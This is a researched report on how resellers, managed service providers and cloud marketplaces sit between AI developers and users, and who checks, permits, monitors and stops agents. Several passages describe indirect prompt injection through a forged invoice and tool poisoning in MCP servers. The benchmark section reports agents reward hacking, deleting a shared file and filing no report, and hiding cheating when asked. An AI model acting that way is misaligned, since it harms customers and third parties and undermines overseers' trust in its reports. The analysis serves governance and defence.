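# Resellers, managed service providers and cloud marketplaces in AI safety governance

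## Who stands between an AI developer and a user

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) did not buy it from the company that made it. The developer, the company that trains an AI model, may sell access to it through a cloud company. A software firm may build a product on the model, and a business may buy that product from the outside firm that manages its computers. Intermediaries are the firms between the developer and the customer that sell, host, list, combine, install or run an AI product. The customer is the organisation that uses the product in its work, and its staff are the users.

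Businesses have bought computing through intermediaries for decades, but AI agents change what can go wrong. An agent is software in which a model uses tools to take actions, such as sending email or changing records, with limited human direction, so it can move money or delete files before anyone checks. AI safety governance, the laws, standards, contracts and company rules meant to keep AI systems from doing harm, therefore has to specify who in the chain from developer to user must check, limit, monitor and, if necessary, stop an agent.

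### What each kind of firm does

The intermediary closest to the developer is usually a cloud platform, a company that hosts models, its own or others', and serves them to customers over the internet. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, for example, sells Anthropic's Claude models to businesses through its Bedrock service (Fortune, 2026). The platform keeps a cut of such sales. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and records the platform's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Requests to the model run through the platform's machines, and the platform can close the account that sends them. The platform can also be an investor in the developer and a supplier to it. According to an April 2026 filing, Amazon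 held a stake in Anthropic worth about $74 billion on paper, and Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for chips and cloud computing.

A marketplace is an online catalogue where many vendors list software and agents, and buyers can order and pay in one place. The big cloud companies each run one and typically charge the vendor a fee on sales. The operator sees orders and bills and can remove a listing, but a listing alone doesn't give it access to a customer's systems.

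Wholesale distributors sell to other sellers rather than to end customers, and earn the margin between the price they pay and the price they charge. (In the EU AI Act, "distributor" is a different, legal role.) Their business was built on hardware, but software reached a record 22.3% of distributors' revenue in the last quarter of 2025, as Flynn (2026) reported for the research firm IDC. Some distributors run their own marketplaces. Pax8, a Denver company, sells cloud software to small businesses through their IT firms. In June 2026 it launched an Agent Store and announced an "Agent Gateway" that lets those IT firms govern the agents and charge for them, as Fairfield reported in *Pax8 Launches New AI Offerings To Help MSPs Build Managed Intelligence Practices* (2026).

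A reseller sells another company's product under that company's terms, sometimes with services of its own, and earns a margin or a commission. A reseller that adds no services handles little beyond the contract and the invoice. An integrator combines products and custom work into one system for a customer, usually for a project fee. During the project, it may hold credentials for everything it connects.

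The managed service provider, or MSP, has the most lasting access. It runs a customer's IT for a recurring fee, usually with administrator rights, so it can create accounts, change permissions and install or remove software. The UK government says these firms have "unprecedented access to clients' IT systems, networks, infrastructure and data". An MSP typically charges a fixed sum for each member of the customer's staff. Analysys Mason's *The MSP landscape* (2019) argued that this fixed revenue gives an MSP a strong incentive to resolve problems efficiently or, better still, to avoid them. AI agents may change this pricing. Pax8's chief executive, Scott Chasin, told Fairfield in *Pax8 CEO Scott Chasin* (2026) to expect a blend of management fees, consumption fees and charges tied to results. An MSP that charges consumption fees earns more when its customers' agents do more work.

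These are names for roles, and one company can hold several. An analyst told Channel Dive, a trade news site, that Accenture made its money from consulting and integration during the pandemic, but that by 2026 half of its revenue came from managed services. Pax8 has gone further and is now a wholesaler, a marketplace, the supplier of an agent and the maker of the console MSPs use to govern it. *8os & 8bot* (Foroudian, October 2026) describes 8bot, a new Pax8 agent with its own cloud computer, browser and files, which Pax8 delivers to small businesses through their MSPs. By default, 8bot can only read, and it needs explicit approval before it changes anything. A companion product, 8os, lets an MSP see all the agents at work across its customers, set rules for them and cap their costs.

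### Routes to a customer

The shortest route has no intermediary: a customer opens an account with the developer and uses the developer's own agent. Large buyers may also get "forward deployed engineers", vendor specialists who work inside the customer's organisation. According to Channel Dive, Alastair Edwards, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in July 2026 that large vendors were handling more AI business directly because their partners did not yet have all the skills for big deployments. For mid-sized and small customers, some cloud and software vendors have instead come to rely more on distributors and resellers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both launched partner programmes.

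A company with programmers can rent a model from the cloud platform where it already keeps its data and build its own agent there. A company without programmers is more likely to buy a finished agent from an agent vendor, a software company that builds on a developer's model and pays the developer or a cloud platform for access.

A sale through a cloud marketplace adds another firm to the chain. Large customers often promise a cloud company a minimum annual spend, and they use its marketplace partly because purchases there can count towards that commitment. Omdia's *Hyperscaler Cloud Marketplace Sales to Hit $163 Billion by 2030* forecasts that business software sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces, which were $30 billion in 2024, will grow more than fivefold by the end of the decade, partly because of AI agents. Distributors and resellers are still involved in marketplace sales.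 The distributor Westcon-Comstor works through Microsoft's marketplace on terms that let resellers keep the customer relationship and add their own services, according to Intelligent Tech Channels.

The longest common route ends with a managed service provider (MSP). For example, one chain runs from Microsoft through Pax8 to Sourcepass, an MSP that joined a group of 14 firms Pax8 had brought together to explore uses for AI agents. This example comes from a Microsoft promotional case study, so it is better evidence that such chains exist than that they work well. Outside the authorised routes, third parties called relays resell access to a developer's model through their own interface, often without permission.

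### An accounting firm and its agent

Suppose an accounting firm with 40 staff uses an agent to read its email and pay the invoices it receives there. An agent vendor built the agent on a developer's model, which a cloud platform hosts. A managed service provider (MSP) with 120 customers ordered the agent from a wholesale distributor's marketplace and installed it for the firm. The firm has dealt only with the MSP.

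The accounting firm pays the MSP, the MSP pays the distributor, the distributor pays the agent vendor, and the vendor pays the cloud platform, which keeps its cut and passes the rest to the developer. The data move more directly: when an invoice arrives, the agent sends the text of the email straight to the cloud platform. The model there processes the text and returns an instruction, such as to pay £4,200 into a particular account. The agent carries out the instruction using the permissions the MSP gave it at installation. The distributor sees none of this unless it also runs a console for managing agents.

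Now suppose the invoice is forged and the email contains text written to steer the model into paying it. The developer has the best idea of how often such text deceives its model, but it doesn't know the accounting firm exists. The agent vendor decided whether a payment needs a person's approval by default. The MSP can cut off the agent's access to the bank, and can do so for all 120 customers if it installed the same agent for them. The accounting firm loses the money. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' failure modes but not the uses, users know the uses but perhaps not the failure modes, and nobody has complete information. They also include the "recipient", who is affected by an agent's action without having had any part in it. Here that might be a genuine supplier whose bill goes unpaid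 because the money is gone.

The MSP in the example is fairly large by one rough measure. Pax8 (2026) reports more than 47,000 IT partners and 800,000 small and mid-sized businesses on its platform, or about 17 businesses per partner, though an MSP might not buy through Pax8 for all of its customers.

### How many firms, and how much passes through them

DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) provides the best evidence of how much businesses the size of the accounting firm rely on outsiders. In these official UK statistics, drawn from a survey of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, 64% of small businesses had an external cyber security provider, compared with 48% of all businesses and 42% of large ones. A general office manager was most often in charge of cyber security at small businesses, and very few had someone in a dedicated IT role for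 it. Only 22% reviewed the security risks that their immediate suppliers posed. The survey asked about security rather than IT in general, so the 64% probably understates how many small firms rely on an outside company for IT.

The UK also has the most careful count of MSPs. For Frontier Economics' *Managed Service Providers Market Study* (2025), which the government commissioned, the data firm Glass.AI searched company websites for about 650 keywords, matched the results against the companies register, and found 12,867 active MSPs in March 2025. The study counted firms that provide another organisation with continuing management, administration or monitoring of its IT, over a network connection or with access to the customer's systems. Frontier Economics acknowledges that the method relies on promotional websites and leaves out sole traders, and that the rise from 11,492 in the previous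 study comes mostly from better detection. Only 239 of the added companies were founded between the two studies.

Micro firms, with fewer than ten staff, made up 65% of the MSPs whose size Frontier Economics could establish, and small firms made up another 24%. However, 321 large firms earned 86% of the revenue. The revenue share needs some caution because turnover data existed for only 12% of the companies, and small companies are the most likely to be exempt from filing it. The ten highest earners include Amazon Web Services, which is also one of the main cloud platforms for AI models.

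Omdia expects 79% of IT spending by small and mid-sized firms worldwide to go through partners of some kind in 2026, with the share lowest in North America at 73%, according to its sister company Channel Dive. About 45% of that partner-delivered spending is on telecommunications, which has little to do with agents. Cloud application software, which is much more relevant, comes to $262 billion and is growing by 22% a year. Across customers of all sizes, Omdia's newer estimate has the partners' share falling from 69% in 2025 to 65% in 2026. Edwards attributes this to a handful of data-centre owners buying servers direct, and estimates that partners still assist with well over 90% of technology purchases in some way. That last figure includes advice as well as sales, and Omdia's clients include the companies it measures, so it is best read as an upper bound on partners' influence. None of these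 figures measures agents specifically.

The most quoted numbers on small firms and AI come from Pax8, which has an obvious interest in them. In its survey for the second quarter of 2026, 61% of small and mid-sized US businesses were actively using AI and 23% had a documented AI policy. The polling firm Propeller Insights surveyed 402 people with a say in technology decisions at companies of 5 to 499 staff, with a margin of error of 4.9 points. A few of the businesses with a policy were only experimenting with AI, so at most about a third of the active users can have had one. Pax8 also sells the solution it recommends. In the same press release, it advises businesses to hire a "managed intelligence provider", its term for an MSP that deploys and governs AI. In an earlier wave of the survey, Pax8 reported that 70% of respondents thought small businesses needed outside technology partners to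 benefit fully from AI. Its chief strategy officer cited the 61% and the 23% again in August 2026, when the trade body GTIA announced an alliance on AI standards for MSPs with Pax8 as its initiating member, according to Channel Insider's *Pax8 Backs GTIA Alliance for Vendor-Neutral AI Standards* (2026).

In the UK survey, only 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of that group had security practices for its risks. Much of the gap between this 31% and Pax8's 61% may come from who answered, since the UK sample includes the very smallest businesses, which Pax8 leaves out. The UK survey is also some months older. The two surveys broadly agree that most small firms take up AI before they write down any rules for it.

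### The claim that governance overlooks this layer

A common complaint about AI rules is that they leave out the firms between developers and users, and one version of it concerns what triggers a legal duty. Several regimes use thresholds based on training compute, the total calculation that went into making a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three: the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP; a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶; and the UK's non-statutory approach uses comparable benchmarks. None of these thresholds attaches a duty to inference, the running of a finished model. Choosing an agent, installing it and giving it access to a bank account all happen after training, so thresholds of this kind cannot cover the firms that do those things.

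Reed and colleagues examined how UK rules for online platforms and financial services, data protection law and the EU AI Act treat the customer who uses an AI system. They argue that regulators hold this user responsible on the assumption that the user understands the risks and can control them. With agents, other parts of the supply chain hold much of that knowledge and control. They propose leaving the main responsibility with the regulated user but giving some to the other firms, according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft paid for the research, though as a cloud platform it would, if anything, take on more duties under such a scheme.

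Academic maps of the AI industry can have the same gap. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants in AI supply chains into six roles. One of these, "intermediaries", covers technical services such as data labelling, fine-tuning and monitoring, which typically have no direct contact with end users. The list does not include resellers and MSPs, which deal directly with customers.

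There is considerable evidence against the complaint. The literature on compute governance has discussed cloud companies for years. Ansari credits Egan and Heim with proposing that the US government require compute providers to verify their customers' identities, much as banks must. He credits Heim and co-authors with the broader idea that cloud companies can act as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. One of the four governance scenarios in Ansari's own analysis covers marketplaces and platforms. The EU AI Act also has a legal role for firms that make a system available without having built it.

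MSPs already figure in security law. The UK government commissioned Frontier Economics' count to learn how many of them its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover. But a security duty only partly answers the complaint. An MSP that guards its administrator accounts well closes off one way for an attacker to reach a customer's agent, but it could still install an agent that pays forged invoices. The duty would also miss most MSPs. Under the criteria Frontier Economics used, the bill would cover only those with at least 50 staff and a turnover above €10 million, which came to between 977 and 2,381 companies, or 8% to 19% of the total. An MSP with 120 small customers could easily fall below that threshold.

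## How intermediaries choose which agents customers get

By the time the accounting firm's MSP offered it an agent, several other companies had already narrowed the choice. The agent vendor had to get its product into a marketplace, a wholesale distributor had to add it to its catalogue, and the MSP had to include it in the standard set it installs for its 120 customers. Default settings then determined which model the agent ran on and what it could do on its first day. Any of these steps could keep a badly behaved agent away from the firm, but the published rules mostly cover correct billing and ordinary software security standards.

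### Getting into a marketplace

Anyone with an AWS account can register as a seller on AWS Marketplace, including MSPs and individuals. The requirements vary with the seller's place of residence and the type of product, according to AWS's *Getting started as a seller*.

AWS Marketplace added a category for AI agents and tools in July 2025, and vendors largely decide for themselves what belongs in it. AWS (2025) invited its partners to categorise their own offerings, and a later AWS guide advised vendors with "existing agentic solutions" to tag them so that buyers could find them more easily. AWS executive Yanchyshyn said in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *AWS adds AI-assisted product listing service to its Marketplace portfolio* that the company had expected about 50 partners at the category's launch and got 900.

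AWS reviews listings before they go live. *A Complete Guide To AWS Marketplace*, by Clazar, which helps vendors sell through cloud marketplaces, lists the steps as registering, meeting the eligibility requirements, writing the listing, completing the technical integration and passing the review. The review can be quick. According to Tackle's *Powering Day 1 Partner Success with AI Agent and Tools*, vendors such as Asana had their launch listings reviewed and ready "within hours". Tackle was advertising the speed of its own listing service, and AWS had invited these vendors and worked closely with them, so other vendors may wait longer. A review lasting a few hours could include an automated test of an agent, but would be too short to observe how it handles a month of invoices.

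Much of the technical integration concerns orders and payment. According to Clazar's *Listing AI agent products*, the vendor of an agent that customers reach over the internet must build and host the page where buyers arrive after purchase and the connection to AWS's sales system. The vendor also manages the listing once it is live. If the agent runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can change its model or instructions after the review without changing what buyers see in the catalogue.

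AWS has a more demanding check for software companies that want to qualify for its partner programmes. The *Partner Hosted Foundational Technical Review* (2025) assesses a product against practices for security, performance and operations. These practices matter for agents too, because an intruder who gets into the vendor's systems may be able to steer every agent that runs there. But agent behaviour is not one of the review's subjects, so an agent could meet high standards on all three and still delete the wrong files when a customer asks it to tidy a folder.

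### How much a store's review catches

Researchers have measured vetting mainly in stores for small add-ons, where they can download listings in bulk or submit test products. In the cleanest experiment, reported in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng and colleagues wrote 234 apps for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant that deliberately broke the store's rules, and Amazon certified all of them. Because the researchers had planted the violations themselves, they knew how many bad products the reviewers had seen and could calculate the share that passed.

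More recent studies examine what marketplaces already offer. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues ran an automated scanner over 31,132 agent skills from two marketplaces. Agent skills are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a particular job. The scanner flagged 26.1% of them for at least one vulnerability, such as code that could leak data, and 5.2% for severe patterns that suggested malicious intent, so most of the flagged vulnerabilities seem to result from carelessness rather than malice. About 87% of the scanner's flags were correct, and it missed roughly a sixth of the vulnerable skills. These errors nearly cancel out, so the true share of vulnerable skills is probably still about a quarter.

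Agents also use tool servers, programs that connect them to a database, a mailbox or some other service. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025), Hasan and colleagues scanned 1,899 open-source servers built on the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for such connections. They found that 5.5% showed signs of "tool poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. The servers came from public code repositories, so the figure describes the pool a catalogue manager has to choose from before any review.

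For *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), Rodriguez and colleagues ran automated conversations with 782 customised versions of ChatGPT from OpenAI's store and used a second model to judge the replies against OpenAI's usage policies. They found signs of a violation in 58.7% of the chatbots.

Nobody can calculate from the three recent studies what share of bad listings passed review, because nobody outside the stores knows how many the reviewers rejected. The studies' rates probably also overstate the problem in a business marketplace, where vendors sign contracts and expect to be paid, whereas hobbyists give away many skills and custom chatbots. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues showed that a small team can automatically test the behaviour of hundreds of listings, so cost is a weak reason for a marketplace not to run such tests.

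### From a catalogue to a standard set

A wholesale distributor picks a much smaller range than a cloud marketplace, so each choice matters more. When Pax8 (2026) launched its Agent Store, it named three of the products in it: Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, ConnectWise Sidekick and Rewst RoboRewsty. It described every product in the store as designed for sale through IT firms and as meeting the standards those firms expect, "including transparent pricing and simplified billing". The announcement names no other standards and mentions no test of what the agents do. Pax8 may well run checks that it left out of the press release, but an MSP that relies on the announcement learns little about how the agents behave.

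Pax8 also makes some of the choices itself. Its staff will design and build agents for an MSP's customers, and the MSP can sell that work under its own name, so a customer may not know that Pax8 designed the agent. Another Pax8 platform, due to enter closed testing in late 2026, will let an MSP build an agent once and deploy it to all its clients.

MSPs have good reasons to standardise. Staff who know one product well can support it for every customer, and a firm with fewer than ten employees can't evaluate thousands of listings, so many MSPs have a use for somebody else's shortlist. AWS publishes one, the MSP Recommended Toolkit, which contains ten approved products. According to *The Only Agent in the Room* (2026), a press release from the software company Fabrix.ai, the company's product is the only one of the ten built specifically for agents, and it was added after seven months of technical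 validation by AWS. That is far longer than the few hours Tackle describes for a marketplace listing, though the validation may have had little to do with safety. Fabrix.ai also says the shortlist comes with up to $50,000 a year in AWS marketing and development funds, open to more than 295 approved MSPs.

Customers have some influence too. Caylent is a consultancy that partners with both AWS and Anthropic. Its chief executive, Valerie Henderson, says in *AWS AI Partner Caylent CEO On Surging Anthropic Claude Demand* (Haranas, 2026) that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become "the single-most-requested technology" among Caylent's customers. Those customers are often large organisations that know what they want. A small business that has an MSP manage its computers is less likely to ask for a product by name.

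Software has also begun to do some of the choosing. AWS Marketplace's assistant, Agent Mode, takes a buyer's written requirements, compares products in depth and drafts a proposal, according to Constellation Research's *AWS Marketplace adds solutions-based offers, Agent Mode*. Yanchyshyn told SiliconANGLE that agents were close to making purchases themselves. Such assistants can compare products only on the information they can find, so if listings contain prices and supported protocols but no results on how products behave, the comparisons will probably leave behaviour out.

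The last stage of selection is the default settings. The office manager who looks after security at many small businesses may never open an agent's settings page, in which case the customer gets the agent as the defaults configure it. Some defaults are cautious. Pax8's 8bot, for example, starts with read-only permission. Others cover more than a customer might expect, including the choice of model. Pax8 plans for its Agent Gateway, the console MSPs will use to govern agents, to supply both leading commercial models and open-source ones, "automatically matching the right model to each task", but it gives no criteria for the match. A gateway that chose models only on price and ability could move a customer's agent to a worse-behaved model without anyone at the MSP or the customer deciding to do so.

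### How much the choice of model matters

The difference between models can be very large. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. One of the tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the letter of a task by cheating. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

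The scenarios used 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Gray Swan counted an agent as cheating if the agent tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, a task an MSP might well give an agent. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

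A catalogue manager can use these results to rule models out, because sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The results are much less useful for ranking the better models. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to the leader's or nearly twice what Gray Swan measured.

The developer's name is a poor guide to how often an agent will cheat, because models from the same developer can differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. An agent described only as "powered by Gemini" could be running on a model that cheated in as few as 8.0% of runs or as many as 62.8%. To use the test results, a catalogue manager would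 have to record which model each agent runs on and require vendors to report any change.

Another of Gray Swan's tests is more relevant to the accounting firm because it measures indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack in the forged-invoice example. The models rank quite differently on this test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a 2.3% chance of falling for at least one of 15 different attacks, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If the attacks were independent and equally strong, each would succeed about 17% of the time against Nemotron and under 0.2% of the time against Argon.

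If each of the MSP's 120 customers faced 15 attacks of this quality, about three would have an agent that obeyed an attacker at least once if the agents ran on Argon, compared with about 113 if they ran on Nemotron. Real losses should be lower in both cases. Gray Swan takes its attacks from competitions in which skilled people try to break models, and an ordinary fraudster is likely to write worse ones. Requiring a person to approve each payment would also stop some of the attacks that fooled the model.

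Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models did much worse than closed ones on prompt injection, and the four in the cheating test scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that a company hosting an open-weight model for its own staff or for third parties would want to know that reasonable alignment was built in by default. A cloud platform or distributor that hosts such a model is in this position, and has no developer adding filters or watching for abuse.

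Another limit of Gray Swan's results is that they describe a model in Gray Swan's own set-up, whereas a product in a catalogue adds its own instructions, tools and permissions, any of which could make the model behave better or worse. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a way to study the effect of instructions. Efroni planted detectable opportunities to cheat in a widely used set of command-line tasks, then varied how much the prompt revealed about them, to test whether a warning prevents only the cheating it describes or also tricks its writer never thought of. Preventing unforeseen tricks matters more to agent vendors, because they write their instructions before they know how an agent will go wrong.

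Results may not carry over from one kind of task to another, so a low score on Gray Swan's everyday tasks does not guarantee good conduct on harder or more adversarial ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber security tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

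Cheating is also hard to count. Efroni notes that testers usually rely on people or other models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. The US standards agency, NIST, had people check every case of successful cheating that its tool flagged in past test records, but warned that the tool could still have missed some. NIST asked readers to treat the counts as what the tool detected rather than as "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

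Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it rates. It sells private evaluations to developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more tests. It pays for the public tests itself, has a written policy on conflicts of interest, and published a result that ranked Nvidia's model last on prompt injection.

### What vendors pay intermediaries to sell

An intermediary's own earnings can also influence what it recommends. The simplest payment is the reseller's margin. Vendors may also pay a rebate after the sale, often for reaching a target. Many sort their partners into tiers and give better discounts or more support to those that sell more or train more staff. Market development funds help pay for advertising and sales events.

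AWS uses most of these incentives. In January 2026 it reorganised its discounts for resellers and MSPs and added rewards for bringing in new customers, Channel Dive reported. In March it announced direct payments to partners that provide managed services, according to ChannelE2E's *AWS Partner Updates Put MSP Revenue, AI Services in Focus*. *AWS Marketplace Lowers Partner Fees In 'Game-Changer' Channel Move* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in October AWS cut its marketplace fee on individually negotiated consulting and support contracts from 2.5% to 0.5%. An integrator that sells a $100,000 project through the marketplace under such a contract now pays AWS $500 instead of $2,500. One partner's chief executive told Haranas that AWS would gain more than marketplace revenue, because customers would also use more of its cloud.

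The changes AWS announced in November 2026 tie partners' income more closely to that use. From January 1, 2027, funding will depend on the revenue AWS can attribute to each partner, according to ChannelBuzz.ca's *AWS rebuilds its MSP program around AI agents* (2026). Partners get credit by tagging the work they set up in a customer's cloud account. Julia Chen, the AWS vice president in charge of the programme, said in CRN's *8 Huge New AWS Partner Programs, Incentives And AI Tech* that AWS can use the tags to see how much revenue came from a partner's work even when an AWS salesperson closed the deal. Chen also told ChannelBuzz.ca that AWS intended to pay more for "agentic" MSPs in 2027.

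From the same date, MSPs in the programme must meet a new checklist, version 8.0, which runs to more than 30 pages and covers governance and security among other subjects. It adds controls for AI governance and for the security of agents, according to DoiT, an MSP in the programme. An MSP will therefore have to satisfy some AI-specific controls as well as generate revenue. The checklist examines how the MSP runs its business, however, and a well-run MSP could still put a poor model behind its agents. (Accreditation of MSPs comes up again later, with direct regulation.)

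AWS has also started to pay partners for results. Chen told ChannelE2E that funding under AWS's Business Value Realization scheme depends on what customers achieve after deployment. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Giving Partners $50K, Post-Sales Support And Better Access* that partners that qualify under the scheme can get $50,000 in marketing funds. This is the payment most likely to favour well-behaved agents, because a customer whose agent has deleted its files is unlikely to report a success. It would do less to discourage harm that the customer can't see or that falls on outsiders.

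A firm can partner with both a developer and a cloud company. Caylent, for example, set up a dedicated practice for Anthropic's products and also sells AWS services. Such a partner can earn from both companies when a customer chooses Claude on AWS, and may earn less if the customer picks a rival model on another cloud. Its advice to choose Claude could still be sound, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were among the seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test. But a customer would have trouble telling whether the partner recommended Claude for its behaviour or for the commission.

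Distributors are moving towards payment by use too. Pax8 has told MSPs that on its planned agent platform they will earn money both on an agent and on the usage it generates. An MSP would then earn more from installing an agent that produces far more text than a task needs, as long as the customer didn't notice or object. Gray Swan counts excessive text generation among the hazards it tracks. Pax8's gateway will let MSPs cap each client's spending, which limits the damage, but the MSP that sets the cap also earns from the spending under it.

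These incentives are well documented, but their effect on safety is much less clear. The results AWS has published for its MSPs are commercial. In CRN's *AWS Boosts MSP Partner Incentives*, Chen said that approved MSPs bring in 91% more customer revenue than traditional resellers, with eight times the retention and three times the consumption. Better firms may be more likely to seek approval, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the payments even on sales. The figures also don't cover incidents or which models the partners chose. High retention could be a mild sign that customers are content with how their agents behave, or it could mean that changing MSPs is difficult. To separate the two, AWS would have to compare incident rates among partners that it pays in different ways, and the tags it now requires would provide much of the data on who set up what.

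## What managed service providers control after installation

Once the accounting firm agrees to buy its agent, the MSP has to let the agent into the firm's systems and keep an eye on it there. That involves seven tasks: creating the agent's identity, granting its permissions, connecting it to mail and finance systems, deciding which actions need a person's approval, keeping logs, reviewing alerts and suspending the agent if something goes wrong. A large company might spread this work over several departments. At a firm with 40 staff and no IT department, either the MSP does it or nobody does. (Cloud companies also publish formal divisions of such tasks, which the next section covers.)

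### How the MSP gets in

Each customer of Microsoft's business software, for example, has a tenant, a separate set of accounts, data and settings in Microsoft's cloud. An MSP works inside its customers' tenants through delegated administration, in which the customer grants administrator roles to the MSP's staff. Under the older arrangement, an MSP could hold the most powerful role, Global Administrator, indefinitely, according to Microsoft's *Granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP) API overview*. Its replacement, GDAP, sets a time limit and divides access into smaller roles. The customer must explicitly grant each MSP the least access it needs, according to Microsoft's *Introduction to granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP)*.

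In practice the managed service provider writes the request, and an office manager who also handles IT is unlikely to know whether the request is too broad. The time limit may well protect the accounting firm more than the firm's consent does.

### Setting the agent up

Microsoft now offers an account type for agents, called an agent identity. According to Microsoft, its record shows the agent's permissions, sign-ins, owners and sponsor, who is the person accountable for the agent's purpose. If nobody creates an identity, the agent may use an employee's account. Then nobody can tell from the logs whether the employee or the agent made a payment, and blocking the agent also locks out the employee. If nobody is named as owner or sponsor, the agent can keep running long after the person who wanted it has left.

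Employees can also add agents. According to Microsoft, an employee who signs in to a third-party agent for the first time may see a consent page that adds the agent to the tenant. An administrator can prevent this only by turning off employees' consent to applications in general. This also blocks harmless applications, as Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns. An MSP that leaves consent on therefore has to keep checking each tenant's registry, which lists its agents, for new ones.

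During installation, the MSP sees the permissions the agent requests and accepts them on the customer's behalf, according to Microsoft. If the invoice agent needs to read only one mailbox but the MSP accepts a request for all 40, one malicious email could give an attacker a way into everybody's mail. Marc Laliberte of the security company WatchGuard warned MSPs in October 2026 that following a vendor's set-up instructions could mean giving a tool administrator rights, and that one review at the start was not enough (Martin, Fairfield and Millward, 2026, *6 MSP Expert Takes For Supporting, Protecting Clients*).

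The connection to the finance system needs its own limits. The MSP could let the agent prepare payments without releasing them, or let it pay only suppliers already on the firm's list. Without such limits, the agent pays the forged £4,200 invoice like any other.

An approval step is reliable only if software outside the model enforces it. If the agent is only instructed to ask before paying, a forged email may lead it to skip that step. Payment software can hold the money until a named person approves, whatever the model does. Microsoft's security guidelines recommend this kind of outside enforcement, according to Channel Insider's *Agentic AI Security Risks Increase Governance Demands for MSPs* (2026). If the MSP sets no approval step, the agent vendor's default applies.

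### Watching it and stopping it

Microsoft's logs record when an agent signs in and when an administrator changes its settings. To see an agent's activity and risks across several customers, the MSP also needs a paid licence, Agent 365, for the agent's users. According to Microsoft, some usage and error figures begin only when the customer activates that licence, so buying it after an incident won't provide those figures for earlier weeks. Without logs, the accounting firm may learn from its bank that £4,200 is gone but never find out which email caused the loss or what else the agent did that day.

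This problem seems common even at organisations with their own IT staff. Business of Tech's *Agents Unchecked* cites a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, in which only 23% said they could see all the agents in their systems and 88% said they could not undo an agent's actions without disruption. Rubrik sells data recovery, so both figures help its sales.

Microsoft also raises alerts when an agent's sign-ins look unusual, for example when it opens something unfamiliar or repeatedly fails to get access. An alert doesn't necessarily stop the agent. Even if an administrator marks an agent as compromised, Microsoft blocks it automatically only if somebody has already set a policy to do so. The alerts would also probably miss the forged invoice, because the agent that pays it uses its normal permissions on a system it opens every day. Somebody has to check what the agent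 did as well as how it signed in. In IT Pro's *The managed service category nobody's named. Yet*, Tricia Carroll of the software company monday.com recommends that MSPs review outputs for errors as part of their continuing work.

At 15 minutes a day for each of the MSP's 120 customers, that review would take technicians 30 hours a day, or about four full-time jobs.

The last task is suspension. An administrator can disable one agent, every agent made from the same template, or all agent identities in a tenant. "Block" in the Microsoft 365 admin centre stops some kinds of agent everywhere, but agents built in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry disappear only from Copilot Chat. Some older agents have no agent identity, so disabling agent identities doesn't affect them. Disabling all agent identities can also break other Microsoft features, and Microsoft warns that it may push teams towards accounts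 that are harder to track. An MSP that has never rehearsed a suspension could choose the wrong control and leave the agent running.

### One template, 120 customers

In May 2026, Microsoft staff said in reply to a question that Agent 365 still had no central administration across customers (Microsoft, 2026). In August, Microsoft released a public preview that lets an MSP view, install and block agents across its customers' tenants from one screen (Microsoft, 2026). According to a guide from AdminDroid, a maker of administration tools, the MSP installs an agent by choosing "All tenants" or particular ones, reviewing the permissions and clicking Install.

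Suppose the MSP applies one template to all 120 customers, each with 40 staff, for a total of 4,800 users. If the template gives the agent access to every mailbox, it exposes 4,800 mailboxes. The template could also protect all 120 companies by requiring a person to approve any payment to a new supplier.

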